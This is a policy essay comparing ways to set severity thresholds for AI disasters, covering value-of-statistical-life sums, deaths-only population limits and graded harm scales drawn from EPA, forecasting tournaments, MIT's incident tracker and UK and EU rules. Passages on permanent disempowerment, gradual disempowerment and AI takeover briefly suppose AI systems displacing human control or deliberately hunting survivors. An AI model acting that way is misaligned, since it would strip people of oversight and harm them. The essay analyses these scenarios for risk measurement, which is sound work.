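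### What EPA changed in 2026

In its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing two common air pollutants, saying it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 [fine particles] and ozone". News outlets reported the change accurately in January 2026, though it is narrower than one headline suggests, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). EPA says it will leave out the dollar figures until it is confident enough in its modelling, and will keep reporting emissions in the meantime. In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2026), the agency said that leaving out the figures doesn't mean ignoring the effect on health.

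EPA still recommends the $7.4 million default VSL on its web page about the subject, which it last updated on January 26, 2026, after the turbine rule came out. The Department of Transportation's $14.2 million figure took effect in March.

Most of EPA's reasons concern how many people the pollution harms, rather than the value of each death. The agency is unsure how dangerous these pollutants are at low concentrations. It also objects to its old shortcut of using one national average benefit for every ton of emissions, because a ton released near a city affects more people than a ton released in a desert. It lists the valuation of deaths as one of several sources of uncertainty.

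This matters for AI thresholds because a summed threshold starts from a number of deaths. Officials can usually count the dead after a plane crash or a nerve agent attack, so most of EPA's objection doesn't apply to those events. It applies much more to a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, because researchers might have to estimate how many patients would otherwise have lived. But a deaths-only or either-or threshold would also have this problem.

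Hubbell and Krupnick reject EPA's reasoning. They say the agency already published ranges as well as single estimates, and that it still puts dollar figures on the costs of regulation, which are also uncertain. They worry most that a benefit without a dollar value is left out of the comparison with costs, which biases the government towards weak rules. Hubbell led the EPA team that developed the agency's software for estimating these benefits, so he is partly defending his own work, but the point about comparison seems right.

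The turbine analysis illustrates the problem. EPA estimates that the rule will save between $33.8 million and $87.0 million from 2025 to 2032, using a 3% discount rate. Its yearly figures for nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, add up to anything from about 765 tons less to 220 tons more over the period. A reader can't tell from this whether the health effects increase the saving or reduce it, or by how much.

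### The case for a single total

A summed threshold still separates nearly identical events, although its supporters sometimes say that it avoids this. With a limit of $1 billion, an event with a total of $999 million is excluded and one with a total of $1,001 million is included. But adding the harms ensures that no excluded event has a higher total than an included one. Under the matching either-or threshold, an excluded event's total can be almost twice that of an included one. A total also lets people report that one disaster came to $1.1 billion and another to $1.98 billion, rather than only that both passed the cut-off.

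A total also helps in judging whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of the disaster with 60 deaths and $0.5 billion of damage. Its expected cost is 1% of $1.1 billion, or $11 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance would be worth up to $5.5 million a year. An either-or threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion would leave this risk out, since the disaster doesn't reach either limit.

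Adding also works well when different people study different harms. Writing E for an expected value, or probability-weighted average:

E[D + vN] = E[D] + v × E[N]

Specialists in engineered diseases can estimate expected deaths, specialists in payment systems can estimate expected losses, and someone else can combine the two. This reduces the practical advantage of either-or thresholds, which also let each group work in its own unit. But the formula gives only the average harm. To find the chance that the total passes $1 billion, analysts also need to know how often large losses and many deaths happen together.

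Insurers also need a money figure for expected losses, but a threshold that adds deaths to economic damage using the VSL would only partly meet that need. The amount an insurer pays for a death depends on its contracts and on court awards, and it may be far from $10 million.

Government practice gives the approach some authority. According to Hubbell and Krupnick, executive orders since President Jimmy Carter have endorsed using the value of a statistical life (VSL) for major health and safety rules. Under a later order, federal agencies must compare costs and benefits for any rule with an expected economic impact of $100 million or more.

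The nearest precedent for adding up the harm from a disaster is probably the set of standard values that the Federal Emergency Management Agency uses in its cost-benefit analyses (FEMA, 2023). The set includes a value of a statistical life (VSL), related values for injuries, and values for lost time and lost electricity and water service. An analyst can use them to add deaths, injuries and power cuts together.

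These agencies use the VSL to decide how much to spend on reducing risks, before anyone knows who will die. A severity threshold instead uses it to describe deaths that have happened or would happen in a given scenario.

### What the method implies about spending on catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley put a price on deaths to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They try to justify the spending with standard cost-benefit analysis, without assuming that future generations matter.

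They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They consider a package of measures for the United States, including vaccine research, better laboratory safety, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list total about $320 billion, with more than 90% for biological threats and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

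Shulman and Thornley think that the package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value of that to the United States follows in a few steps:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five billion of fewer than nine billion people, so an average American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9.
2. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
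3. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

That is well above the $400 billion cost. The paper also calls several of these assumptions too cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The paper suggests that the value per death might need to be higher still, because both EPA and the UK Treasury have recommended higher values for cancer deaths than for accidental deaths, and dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic would also be worse than dying in an accident.

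The weakest step is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit the current evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim clearer, but the figure is still a judgement. It leaves some room for error, because the package would break even at a reduction of about 0.062 points, or one world in 1,600, if their other assumptions stayed the same. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, so the package would need to remove only a small part of it.

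*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to a 2022 forecasting tournament. The post covers disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The tournament's superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 0.73% chance that AI would cause one by 2050. Cutting that risk by one-hundredth of its size would be worth about $8.4 billion to the United States, at $7 million per death and a 3% discount rate.

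The experts in the tournament put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, which would multiply the result by almost seven, to about $58 billion. Moving from the bottom to the top of the Department of Transportation's range for the value of a statistical life would multiply it by only 2.4. Disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is therefore affects this calculation more than disagreement about how to value a death.

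Neither calculation requires a threshold that adds deaths and economic damage together. A government could define catastrophe by deaths alone and still use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to decide how much to spend on preventing one. But if it already puts a price on deaths when it sets its budgets, using the same price in its definition of catastrophe would let it compare those budgets directly with the threshold.

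Some estimates of real disasters already combine many kinds of loss. Shulman and Thornley cite an October 2020 estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, based on a projection of 625,000 deaths. At $7 million each, those deaths would account for about $4.4 trillion, just over a quarter of the total. The country's confirmed deaths later passed 1.2 million, and counting the additional deaths at the same value would add about $4 trillion to the estimate.

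### Whether a total hides too much

A total of $1.1 billion could mean either 110 deaths or a fire that destroyed a data centre and hurt nobody. Anyone responding would need to know which had happened.

The simple answer is to publish the deaths and the damage beside the total, so that readers who disagree with the value placed on a death can substitute their own. For example, a report could list 60 deaths and $500 million of damage beside a total of $1.1 billion, calculated at $10 million per death. EPA did something similar when it tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024. In an announcement quoted by Hubbell and Krupnick, the agency said the new standard would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and 290,000 lost workdays, with net health benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032. Its software also produced ranges for both the number of health effects and their dollar value, so officials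 could show how uncertain each was.

Publishing the death and damage figures separately doesn't change what the threshold triggers. That hardly matters if the only consequence is a duty to report the event within 15 days, because the report can include both figures. But if legislators want a mass poisoning to trigger a public health inquiry and a large theft to trigger a financial one, officials can't tell from a combined total which to open. Legislators would need separate thresholds for those inquiries, even if they used a combined one to define a catastrophe.

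## The view that only deaths should count

A deaths-only threshold excludes economic damage, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a death. Forecasters use it mainly for the largest disasters and usually set it as a share of the human population.

### Ten per cent of humanity

In two projects, the Forecasting Research Institute has set its threshold at the death of 10% of humanity within five years. One is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The other is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which produced the institute's 2026 survey.

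*Ragnarök Question Series* (Besiroglu, 2018), a set of questions on Metaculus, uses a slightly different test. Its opening question is whether the total human population will fall by at least 10% during any five-year period by 2100.

Counting the population makes the test stricter than counting deaths. In an ordinary year there are about 130 million births and 60 million deaths, so the world's population of 8.3 billion grows by about 350 million in five years. A catastrophe has to cancel that growth before the population falls at all. If births continued as usual, a 10% fall would take

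830 million + 350 million = 1.18 billion extra deaths

A disaster that killed one billion people would therefore meet the institute's definition but might not meet Besiroglu's. It would be more likely to meet Besiroglu's if it also stopped people from having children.

The institute's definition is also ambiguous about which deaths count. Its survey question asks whether more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of the five years will be dead by the end. Close to 300 million people would die in that time anyway. If those deaths count, a catastrophe needs to kill only a little over 530 million more. The institute probably doesn't intend this, because it also describes the question as about a catastrophe "leading to the deaths" of more than 10%.

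*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, also defines catastrophic risks as those affecting about 10% of the global population, but it counts everyone affected, not only those who die. One of its historical examples is the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people, at most about 6% of humanity at the time. The flu would therefore fail the other two tests.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* says it's unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet the 2022 tournament's thresholds. It estimates that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over a few decades. The Second World War killed about 3%.

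### The case for leaving money out

A death limit doesn't need a price year or an exchange rate. This is especially useful for questions about the distant future, and both the tournament and Besiroglu's series include questions about 2100. If prices rise by 2% a year, a limit of $1 billion written today will be worth about $230 million in today's money by then. An author can specify a price year, but the correction gets less reliable as the economy changes, because people in 2100 will buy many things that had no price in 2026. A limit of 10% of humanity needs no correction, and the number of deaths it requires rises if the population grows.

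Supporters can also argue that people can rebuild lost wealth but can't bring back the dead. Japan and West Germany both regained their pre-war output within about ten years of the end of the Second World War. But rebuilding uses labour and materials that people could have put to other uses, and economic damage measures that cost, so a recoverable loss can still be very large. The argument works better for a threshold like killing 10% of humanity, which is meant to identify disasters that the world might struggle to recover from at all.

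The third argument is that economic loss has to be measured against a baseline, and AI makes the baseline hard to choose. Suppose AI raises American output by 3% in a year, and a failure of AI systems cuts it by 1%. The country has lost about $300 billion compared with the same year without the failure, enough to meet most of the dollar thresholds proposed for AI disasters. But it is still 2% richer than it would have been without AI, so there is no loss if that is the baseline.

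The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of cybercrime have a similar problem. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert in the institute's survey expected losses of $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. Losses in the rapid case would be about $49 billion higher than in 2025 and $24 billion higher than in the slow case. Neither difference isolates the harm done by AI, since criminals would use AI in the slow case too.

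This argument is weaker for direct losses. An insurer can work out the cost of replacing a burnt-out data centre without estimating how large the economy would have been, and a bank can count stolen money. Deaths can also need a baseline. If self-driving lorries kill 500 people a year on roads where human drivers would have killed 2,000, they either caused 500 deaths or prevented 1,500, depending on the comparison. Most thresholds avoid this problem by counting the deaths from a particular event, and they could treat damage the same way. The baseline problem is therefore a good reason to count only direct economic losses, but a weaker reason to ignore economic damage altogether.

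### Disasters with few deaths

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a country's payment systems for a month, costs $500 billion and kills 20 people. A deaths-only threshold of 50 would exclude it but include a ferry accident that killed 51. Lowering the threshold to 20 would include this attack, along with many ordinary accidents, but would still exclude an equally costly attack that killed nobody.

Attacks like this are close to what forecasters expect. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI harm events with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often expected them to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fewer expected them to come from transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

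Defenders of a deaths-only threshold can reply that a crippling attack would kill many people. If a region lost electricity for weeks, patients would die in hospitals and clean water would run short. Those deaths would count toward the threshold even if investigators struggled to establish their number. This reply works well for attacks on power or water, but less well for attacks on banks, which could cause enormous losses before anyone died.

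People who would count only deaths can also argue that financial disasters belong in a separate category. That makes sense when the question is about threats to humanity's survival, because a country can lose $500 billion without coming close to collapse. It makes much less sense for a law that requires companies to report disasters, because a government would want to know about a $500 billion loss even if no one had died.

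### Loss of control without mass death

A different kind of disaster might leave everyone alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and permanent disempowerment. In the third outcome, humanity loses any real influence over its long-term future and any realistic way to regain it. This could happen without a sudden catastrophe, and people might still be prosperous.

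*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes what a relatively mild version could look like. AI systems do more and more of the work, so the share of national income paid for human labour falls towards zero. People still benefit from growth because they own capital or receive government payments, but AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. The economy appears to thrive while people lose the ability to direct it.

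A loss of control in which nobody dies and output rises wouldn't meet a deaths-only threshold. Adding economic damage, either as a separate limit or as part of a sum, wouldn't change that. The example is therefore an objection to measuring catastrophe only by deaths and dollars.

People also disagree about how plausible such a scenario is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Sienicki and Sienicki accept the possibility but stress that handing decisions to AI isn't enough by itself, because people may still be able to replace the systems or change the arrangement.

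That condition makes permanent disempowerment hard to turn into a threshold. Someone would have to judge that people could never regain control, perhaps while most people were living comfortably. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues put a simpler question to 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed strongly about AI: when would AI displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023?

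Even this doesn't identify a catastrophe, because some participants might welcome the change. For example, people could choose to rely on AI advisers and be happy with the result. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, acknowledged that its definition of AI takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Until someone finds a better definition, it seems sensible to ask about deaths and loss of control separately, so that the vagueness of one question doesn't make the other less clear.

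### Using several death limits

Requiring the deaths of 10% of humanity excludes almost every past disaster. It would also exclude an AI-designed disease that killed 700 million people, even though that would be among the worst disasters in history.

The high threshold can also make a forecast misleading. In written comments for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, forecasters disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe would reach 10%. Some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. These forecasters could give the 10% catastrophe a low probability partly because they expect a smaller disaster first. A reader who saw only that probability might think they weren't worried.

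Asking about several limits solves this. Forecasters have used a wide range of limits, and *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* used two lower ones. The table gives approximate numbers for today's population, ignoring births and ordinary deaths.

| Limit | Deaths needed today | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of humanity | 8.3 million | *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, longer list |
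| 1% in less than ten years | 83 million | *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, shorter list |
| 10% in five years | 830 million | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 60% in five years | 5 billion | Rosenberg and colleagues, as a check on their main question |
| 95% | 7.9 billion | Besiroglu |
| fewer than 5,000 people left | almost 8.3 billion | the 2022 tournament's definition of extinction |

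An advantage of the lower limits is that some past disasters have met them. The longer list has 85 disasters, including 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics. Eighty of them happened in the last 2,000 years or so, about one every 25 years. The shorter list has 17, consisting of eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Researchers can use these lists to estimate how often such disasters happen, although records of older ones are patchy and none involved AI. For a limit of 10% in five years, they have few or no past examples to use.

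The higher limits help distinguish between causes. A nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity, but Astral Codex Ten considers it very unlikely to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, because some would survive in bunkers or on remote islands. Participants in the tournament gave AI the highest chance of causing extinction, perhaps because an AI system could deliberately hunt down survivors.

The Metaculus series links its limits together. After the opening question, Tamay Besiroglu asks whether a global catastrophe, if one happens, will be due to an AI failure, and then whether an AI catastrophe will reduce the population by at least 95%. Multiplying the answers gives a rough chance of near-extinction from AI:

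P(10% fall) × P(AI is the cause, if there is a fall) × P(95% fall, if AI is the cause)

The result is rough because different people answer each question. A group that is unusually worried about AI might dominate one question but not another, so the product might not match any forecaster's opinion.

Using several death limits deals with the objection that 10% is too high. It still excludes the attack on payment systems, because an event with no deaths falls below every limit.

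### Economic output at the extreme

Money comes back into the definition when forecasters try to describe a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Rosenberg and colleagues counted human extinction as an existential catastrophe, and also "unrecoverable collapse", which could happen in either of two ways:

- World GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years.
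- The human population stays below one million for at least a million years.

In both cases, the period must be continuous and begin before 2100. Nobody will be able to check the result after a million years, so for forecasters the number means a collapse that is effectively permanent.

World GDP was about $100 trillion in 2022, so the first test requires a fall of about 99%. It covers some disasters that the population test does not. If a billion people survived but each produced only $900 worth of goods and services a year, world GDP would be $900 billion. That output would be low enough to count as a collapse, even though the population would be a thousand times too large.

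This use of money avoids two of the usual problems. The argument that people can rebuild lost wealth doesn't apply, because the test covers only cases where they fail to. Forecasters don't need to estimate what output would have been without the disaster, because the test uses the level of GDP, not the amount lost. The test does need a price year, and it's hard to say what 2022 dollars would mean to a society thousands of years from now. But a fall of 99% is so large that a moderate error in adjusting prices would rarely change the answer.

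The two tests still leave out a takeover in which AI systems keep several million people alive and run a growing economy. The researchers originally wanted to include a permanent dystopia, but they couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether one had happened.

In a separate set of questions about the next thousand years, Rosenberg and colleagues included outcomes that were less extreme or harder to measure in deaths or money. These included a 50% fall in population caused by AI systems with the wrong goals, and a fall in average self-rated well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The sceptical and worried groups were much closer together on this wider set of outcomes than on existential catastrophe by 2100, though the longer period also helps explain that. A takeover that made people miserable would meet the well-being test even if nobody died and the economy kept growing, but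 one that left them content would not.

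## The view that each kind of harm should keep its own scale

People who favour graded scales want to count harms such as damage to democracy without deciding how many deaths or dollars they are worth. On a graded scale with a column for democracy, a takeover could reach the top level even if it killed nobody and the economy kept growing.

### The table behind the expert survey

The most detailed scale of this kind for AI is the table that Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, gave to their 272 experts. Five of its ten columns appear below in shortened form. The other five cover property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, discrimination, and human and civil rights.

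| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | minor injuries at most | under $10,000 | brief local disruption | slight irregularities at most | contained leak of basic data |
| 2 Minor | serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | city-wide power cut | election interference | data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | hospitals unable to function | systematic voter suppression | data on up to 1 million people |
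| 4 Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | several cities without power | authoritarian takeover | data on more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | several countries without power | global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that nobody can undo | total surveillance state |

The levels are much wider for deaths than for money. "Severe" covers a hundredfold range of financial losses but a ten-thousandfold range of deaths, from about 100 to a million. A chemical leak that killed 150 people and an epidemic that killed 900,000 would get the same rating, although the epidemic would be 6,000 times deadlier. Two financial losses between $10,000 and $10 billion that differed by a factor of 6,000 would always get different ratings.

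The money column also has a gap between "severe", which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. In an earlier version, "catastrophic" started at $10 billion. Six experts who tested that version while thinking aloud found this too low compared with the other levels. Saeri and colleagues also noticed that some risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They raised the "catastrophic" threshold to $100 billion but left the level below it unchanged.

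They considered adding a sixth level to fill the gap but thought it would make the survey too taxing. Extending "severe" up to $100 billion would have closed the gap without one. The gap doesn't affect whether a loss counts as a catastrophe, because $50 billion is clearly below the threshold. It matters more for the survey, because an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round up or down, and experts may not all have rounded the same way.

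It's also unclear whether the limits apply to one event or to a total. The survey question, which MIT FutureTech reproduces, was how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk over five years. At least one expert seems to have added up the years. This expert thought the economic harm from discrimination by AI systems was sure to exceed $2 billion a year and would be hard to keep under $20 billion a year. Over five years those figures come to $10 billion and $100 billion, which are the two edges of the gap.

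On that reading, a steady problem can become a catastrophe by continuing long enough. Americans lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the FBI. At that rate, losses would total about $100 billion in five years, although AI would be responsible for only part of them. An expert who pictured one enormous fraud would have given a much lower probability.

The same comment on discrimination illustrates another weakness. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, perhaps because it was easy to quantify, and neglected the rest. The table has a column for discrimination, yet this expert argued mostly from lives and dollars. Another expert, rating the same risk, wrote about whole groups of people losing access to jobs, housing and healthcare. Both followed the instructions, but the survey averaged their answers even though they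 had measured different things.

### Rating incidents that have already happened

The columns come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023) separates tangible harms, such as injury and property damage, from intangible ones, which nobody can observe directly or which have no physical effect. Tangible harms are easier to detect, so the data on them are more consistent. The framework lists common kinds of harm and lets users add their own.

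*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that rates real incidents on a severity scale built from CSET's categories. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, and rates each incident from 1 to 5 for each kind of harm. The tool became MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, now covers 1,600 incidents.

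The tracker started with CSET's ten kinds of harm. MIT has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. It could add these without changing the existing ratings. This is an advantage over a summed threshold, which can't include a new kind of harm until someone converts it to a common unit.

MIT reports that the language model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the model can only rate what the reports contain. A rating of 1, "negligible", covers both slight harm and no reported harm, so a 1 for psychological harm may only mean that the reports didn't mention any.

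The tracker also misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives other examples: AI's energy use, students' overreliance on AI, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. These rarely show up as separate incidents. Adding more columns doesn't help, because the difficulty is deciding what to rate rather than choosing a unit. The British government assesses slow harms separately from emergencies, using a different method, and it includes the evolving impact of AI among the slow harms.

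### Turning many ratings into one answer

Anyone deciding whether an event is a catastrophe still has to combine the columns. Suppose a cyberattack on payment systems costs $150 billion and hurts nobody. It rates 5 for money and 1 for deaths. The attack is a catastrophe if the highest rating is used, but the average of the two is 3, which is only "substantial". Averaging all ten columns, with a 1 in each of the others, gives 1.4.

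The choice of rule matters just as much for other disasters. The table below compares the payment attack with two more:

- a pandemic that rates 5 for deaths and money, 4 for infrastructure and 1 for everything else
- the collapse of a country, which rates 4 in every column

| Event | Highest rating | Average of ten | Columns at 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment attack | 5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Pandemic | 5 | 2.1 | 3 |
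| Collapse of a country | 4 | 4.0 | 10 |

Averaging the ratings gives an absurd result for the pandemic. It kills more than a million people and wrecks the economy, yet its average is close to "minor" because it involves no data leaks or election rigging. Using only the highest rating works poorly for the collapse, because half a million deaths, an authoritarian takeover and a nationwide blackout together rank below an attack that caused only financial losses.

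The average rating is worse than the highest rating for defining a catastrophe, because it depends on how many kinds of harm the table lists. When MIT went from ten kinds of harm to thirteen, the average for the same purely financial attack would have fallen from 1.4 to about 1.3. Missing information also lowers the average, since an unreported harm counts as a 1. The highest rating is affected much less, and adding a kind of harm can raise it but never lower it.

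A third possibility is to count the columns with high ratings. One page of the tracker lists incidents with moderate or high scores for several kinds of harm, and MIT found that their number almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. A threshold could require a 5 in any column or a 4 in at least three, which would include all three disasters above. However, this rule could count the same loss twice. A fire that destroys a $2 billion data centre could rate 4 for property damage and 4 again for financial loss, so a single loss would supply two of the three 4s required.

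In the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015), officials scored each emergency from 0 to 5 for deaths, injuries and illness, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact, then took the mean. An attack on the banks that scored 5 for economic harm and 1 in each of the other four categories would have had an overall score of 1.8.

By 2023, the UK government's risk assessment covered seven kinds of impact. The government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) mentions combining them into one score but gives no formula. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the government, says the overall impact is "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven, which sounds much closer to taking the highest rating than to combining them all.

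One change in the 2026 register fits that reading. Officials raised the rating for a failure of the water supply to 5, "catastrophic", after finding that it would disrupt essential services far more than they had thought. Essential services are one of the seven kinds of impact, so in a plain average an extra point for them would add only 0.14. An emergency could hardly average 5 unless it also did the most severe damage to international relations and the environment. The guide's wording is loose, though, and officials may use something more complicated than the maximum.

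Britain also sets its top level much lower than Saeri and colleagues do. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, an article on the register, associates "catastrophic" with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. An attack that killed 5,000 people would count as catastrophic on the British register but only "severe" in the expert survey, where the catastrophic level requires a million deaths. A lower threshold makes sense for one country's emergency planners. But the damage thresholds are much closer together than the death thresholds, so the two scales also weigh deaths against damage differently. If "tens of billions" begins at £10 billion, the British thresholds imply about £10 million per death, not far from the values American agencies use.

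Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the register rates a cyberattack on the water system as "moderate", which covers up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

### Averaging over probabilities

People also average levels when they summarise a forecast. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the survey results, multiplies each level's number by the probability that experts gave it. Its worked example is a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic:

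0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

The result falls between "minor" and "substantial". This calculation treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as no bigger than the step from 1 to 2, but in the money column each step multiplies the loss by about a hundred or more. Suppose a minor loss is $100,000, a substantial one $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $1 trillion, which are the middles of the ranges on a logarithmic scale. The expected loss is then

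0.30 × $100,000 + 0.30 × $10 million + 0.15 × $1 billion + 0.05 × $1 trillion ≈ $50 billion

Almost all of that expected damage comes from the 5% chance of catastrophe. On the same scale, a level of 2.55 would be a loss of roughly $1 million. An average level is therefore a reasonable guide to a typical outcome but a very poor guide to expected damage. In the survey, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers have the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, even though experts thought dangerous capabilities were more likely to lead to catastrophe.

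### What separate columns protect

The best argument for graded scales is that counting deaths and dollars barely captures some serious harms. Hoffmann describes dozens of incidents in which people used AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, overwhelmingly of women and girls. Such images may cause no deaths and little measurable economic damage, so they add almost nothing to a total that combines the two.

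An economist could try to put a price on these harms by asking people what they would pay to avoid them. That works less well for political rights. Rich people would pay more than poor people to keep the vote, but a rich person's right to vote isn't supposed to be worth more to a country than a poor person's.

The survey results suggest that the extra columns affected the ratings. Concentration of power and false information were both among the five most severe risks, with mean ratings of 3.47 and 3.44, just behind weapons and cyberattacks at 3.49. Those ratings would be hard to explain by deaths and financial losses alone, although some experts may have been thinking of the deaths that false information can cause.

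The table had no column for harm to AI systems, though their welfare was another of the survey's 24 risks. Experts' comments showed that this omission affected their ratings, and some had taken the question to be about harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues dropped the topic from their charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it was unimportant.

### Comparisons hidden in the rows

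Critics can reply that each row of the table still compares unlike harms, and that some of the comparisons look wrong. A leak of data on just over a million people and an accident that kills 100 are both "severe". Election interference is "minor", the same rating as non-fatal injuries and losses under $1 million, so it ranks below a single death. Many people would reject both comparisons if they saw them stated. When an event's highest rating determines its overall severity, these comparisons affect which events count, just as an explicit price per death does in a summed threshold.

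Saeri and colleagues concede most of this. They ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression but don't answer. They say fixing the problem would take a separate study in which experts agreed on the levels themselves.

Their defence is that they needed a common scale to compare 24 very different risks. A stronger defence is that a threshold with no column for democracy still compares democracy with deaths, because it gives democracy's collapse no weight. If the comparison is in a table, people can at least find and correct a bad one. They don't need dollars to do this, since they can ask which of two events is worse and move the entries until each row looks about right.

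Supporters of graded scales who give that answer can't also claim, as supporters sometimes do, that the harms can't be compared at all. Anyone who believes this can publish the ten ratings side by side and let each trigger its own response, but can't also have an overall level called "catastrophic".

The European Union's AI Act (2024) takes another route, with separate kinds of harm but no levels and no numbers. It defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

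- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Any one of these kinds of harm is enough to meet the definition, as with the highest-rating rule. Harm to rights counts if somebody broke existing law, so legislators didn't have to invent a scale of oppression or decide how many deaths a violation is worth. The drawback is a very low threshold. One death meets it, and the definition alone provides no way to distinguish one death from a thousand.

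A law about catastrophes would need a higher bar, which is difficult to write for intangible harms. In the experts' table, an authoritarian takeover is level 4 and authoritarian "lock-in" is level 5. The difference is partly whether anyone will ever be able to reverse it, which nobody could know at the time. A developer with 15 days to report a catastrophe can usually find out how many people died, but couldn't find out whether a new dictatorship was permanent.

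## Whether one price per death can hold at the scale of a catastrophe

A summed threshold assumes that the last death in a disaster is worth the same number of dollars as the first. For a disaster that kills 100 people this is a safe assumption. For one that kills a tenth of humanity, which is how the Forecasting Research Institute defines a global catastrophe, it gives a strange result. At $10 million each, those deaths come to

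830 million × $10 million = $8.3 quadrillion

The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, so this sum is about 70 years of output. It is also 15 times the $550 trillion at which Stix and colleagues place human extinction.

At this size, economic damage barely adds to the total. Losing a full year of world output as well would raise it by only 1.4%. A summed threshold of $8.3 quadrillion is in practice a deaths-only threshold, because losing all the world's output for 50 years still wouldn't reach it.

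Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, calculate that at a typical value of a statistical life, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. They conclude that adding up individual values overstates what a society would pay to save very large numbers of lives.

### Why the price falls as the risk grows

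Economists write the value of a statistical life as

VSL = u / u′

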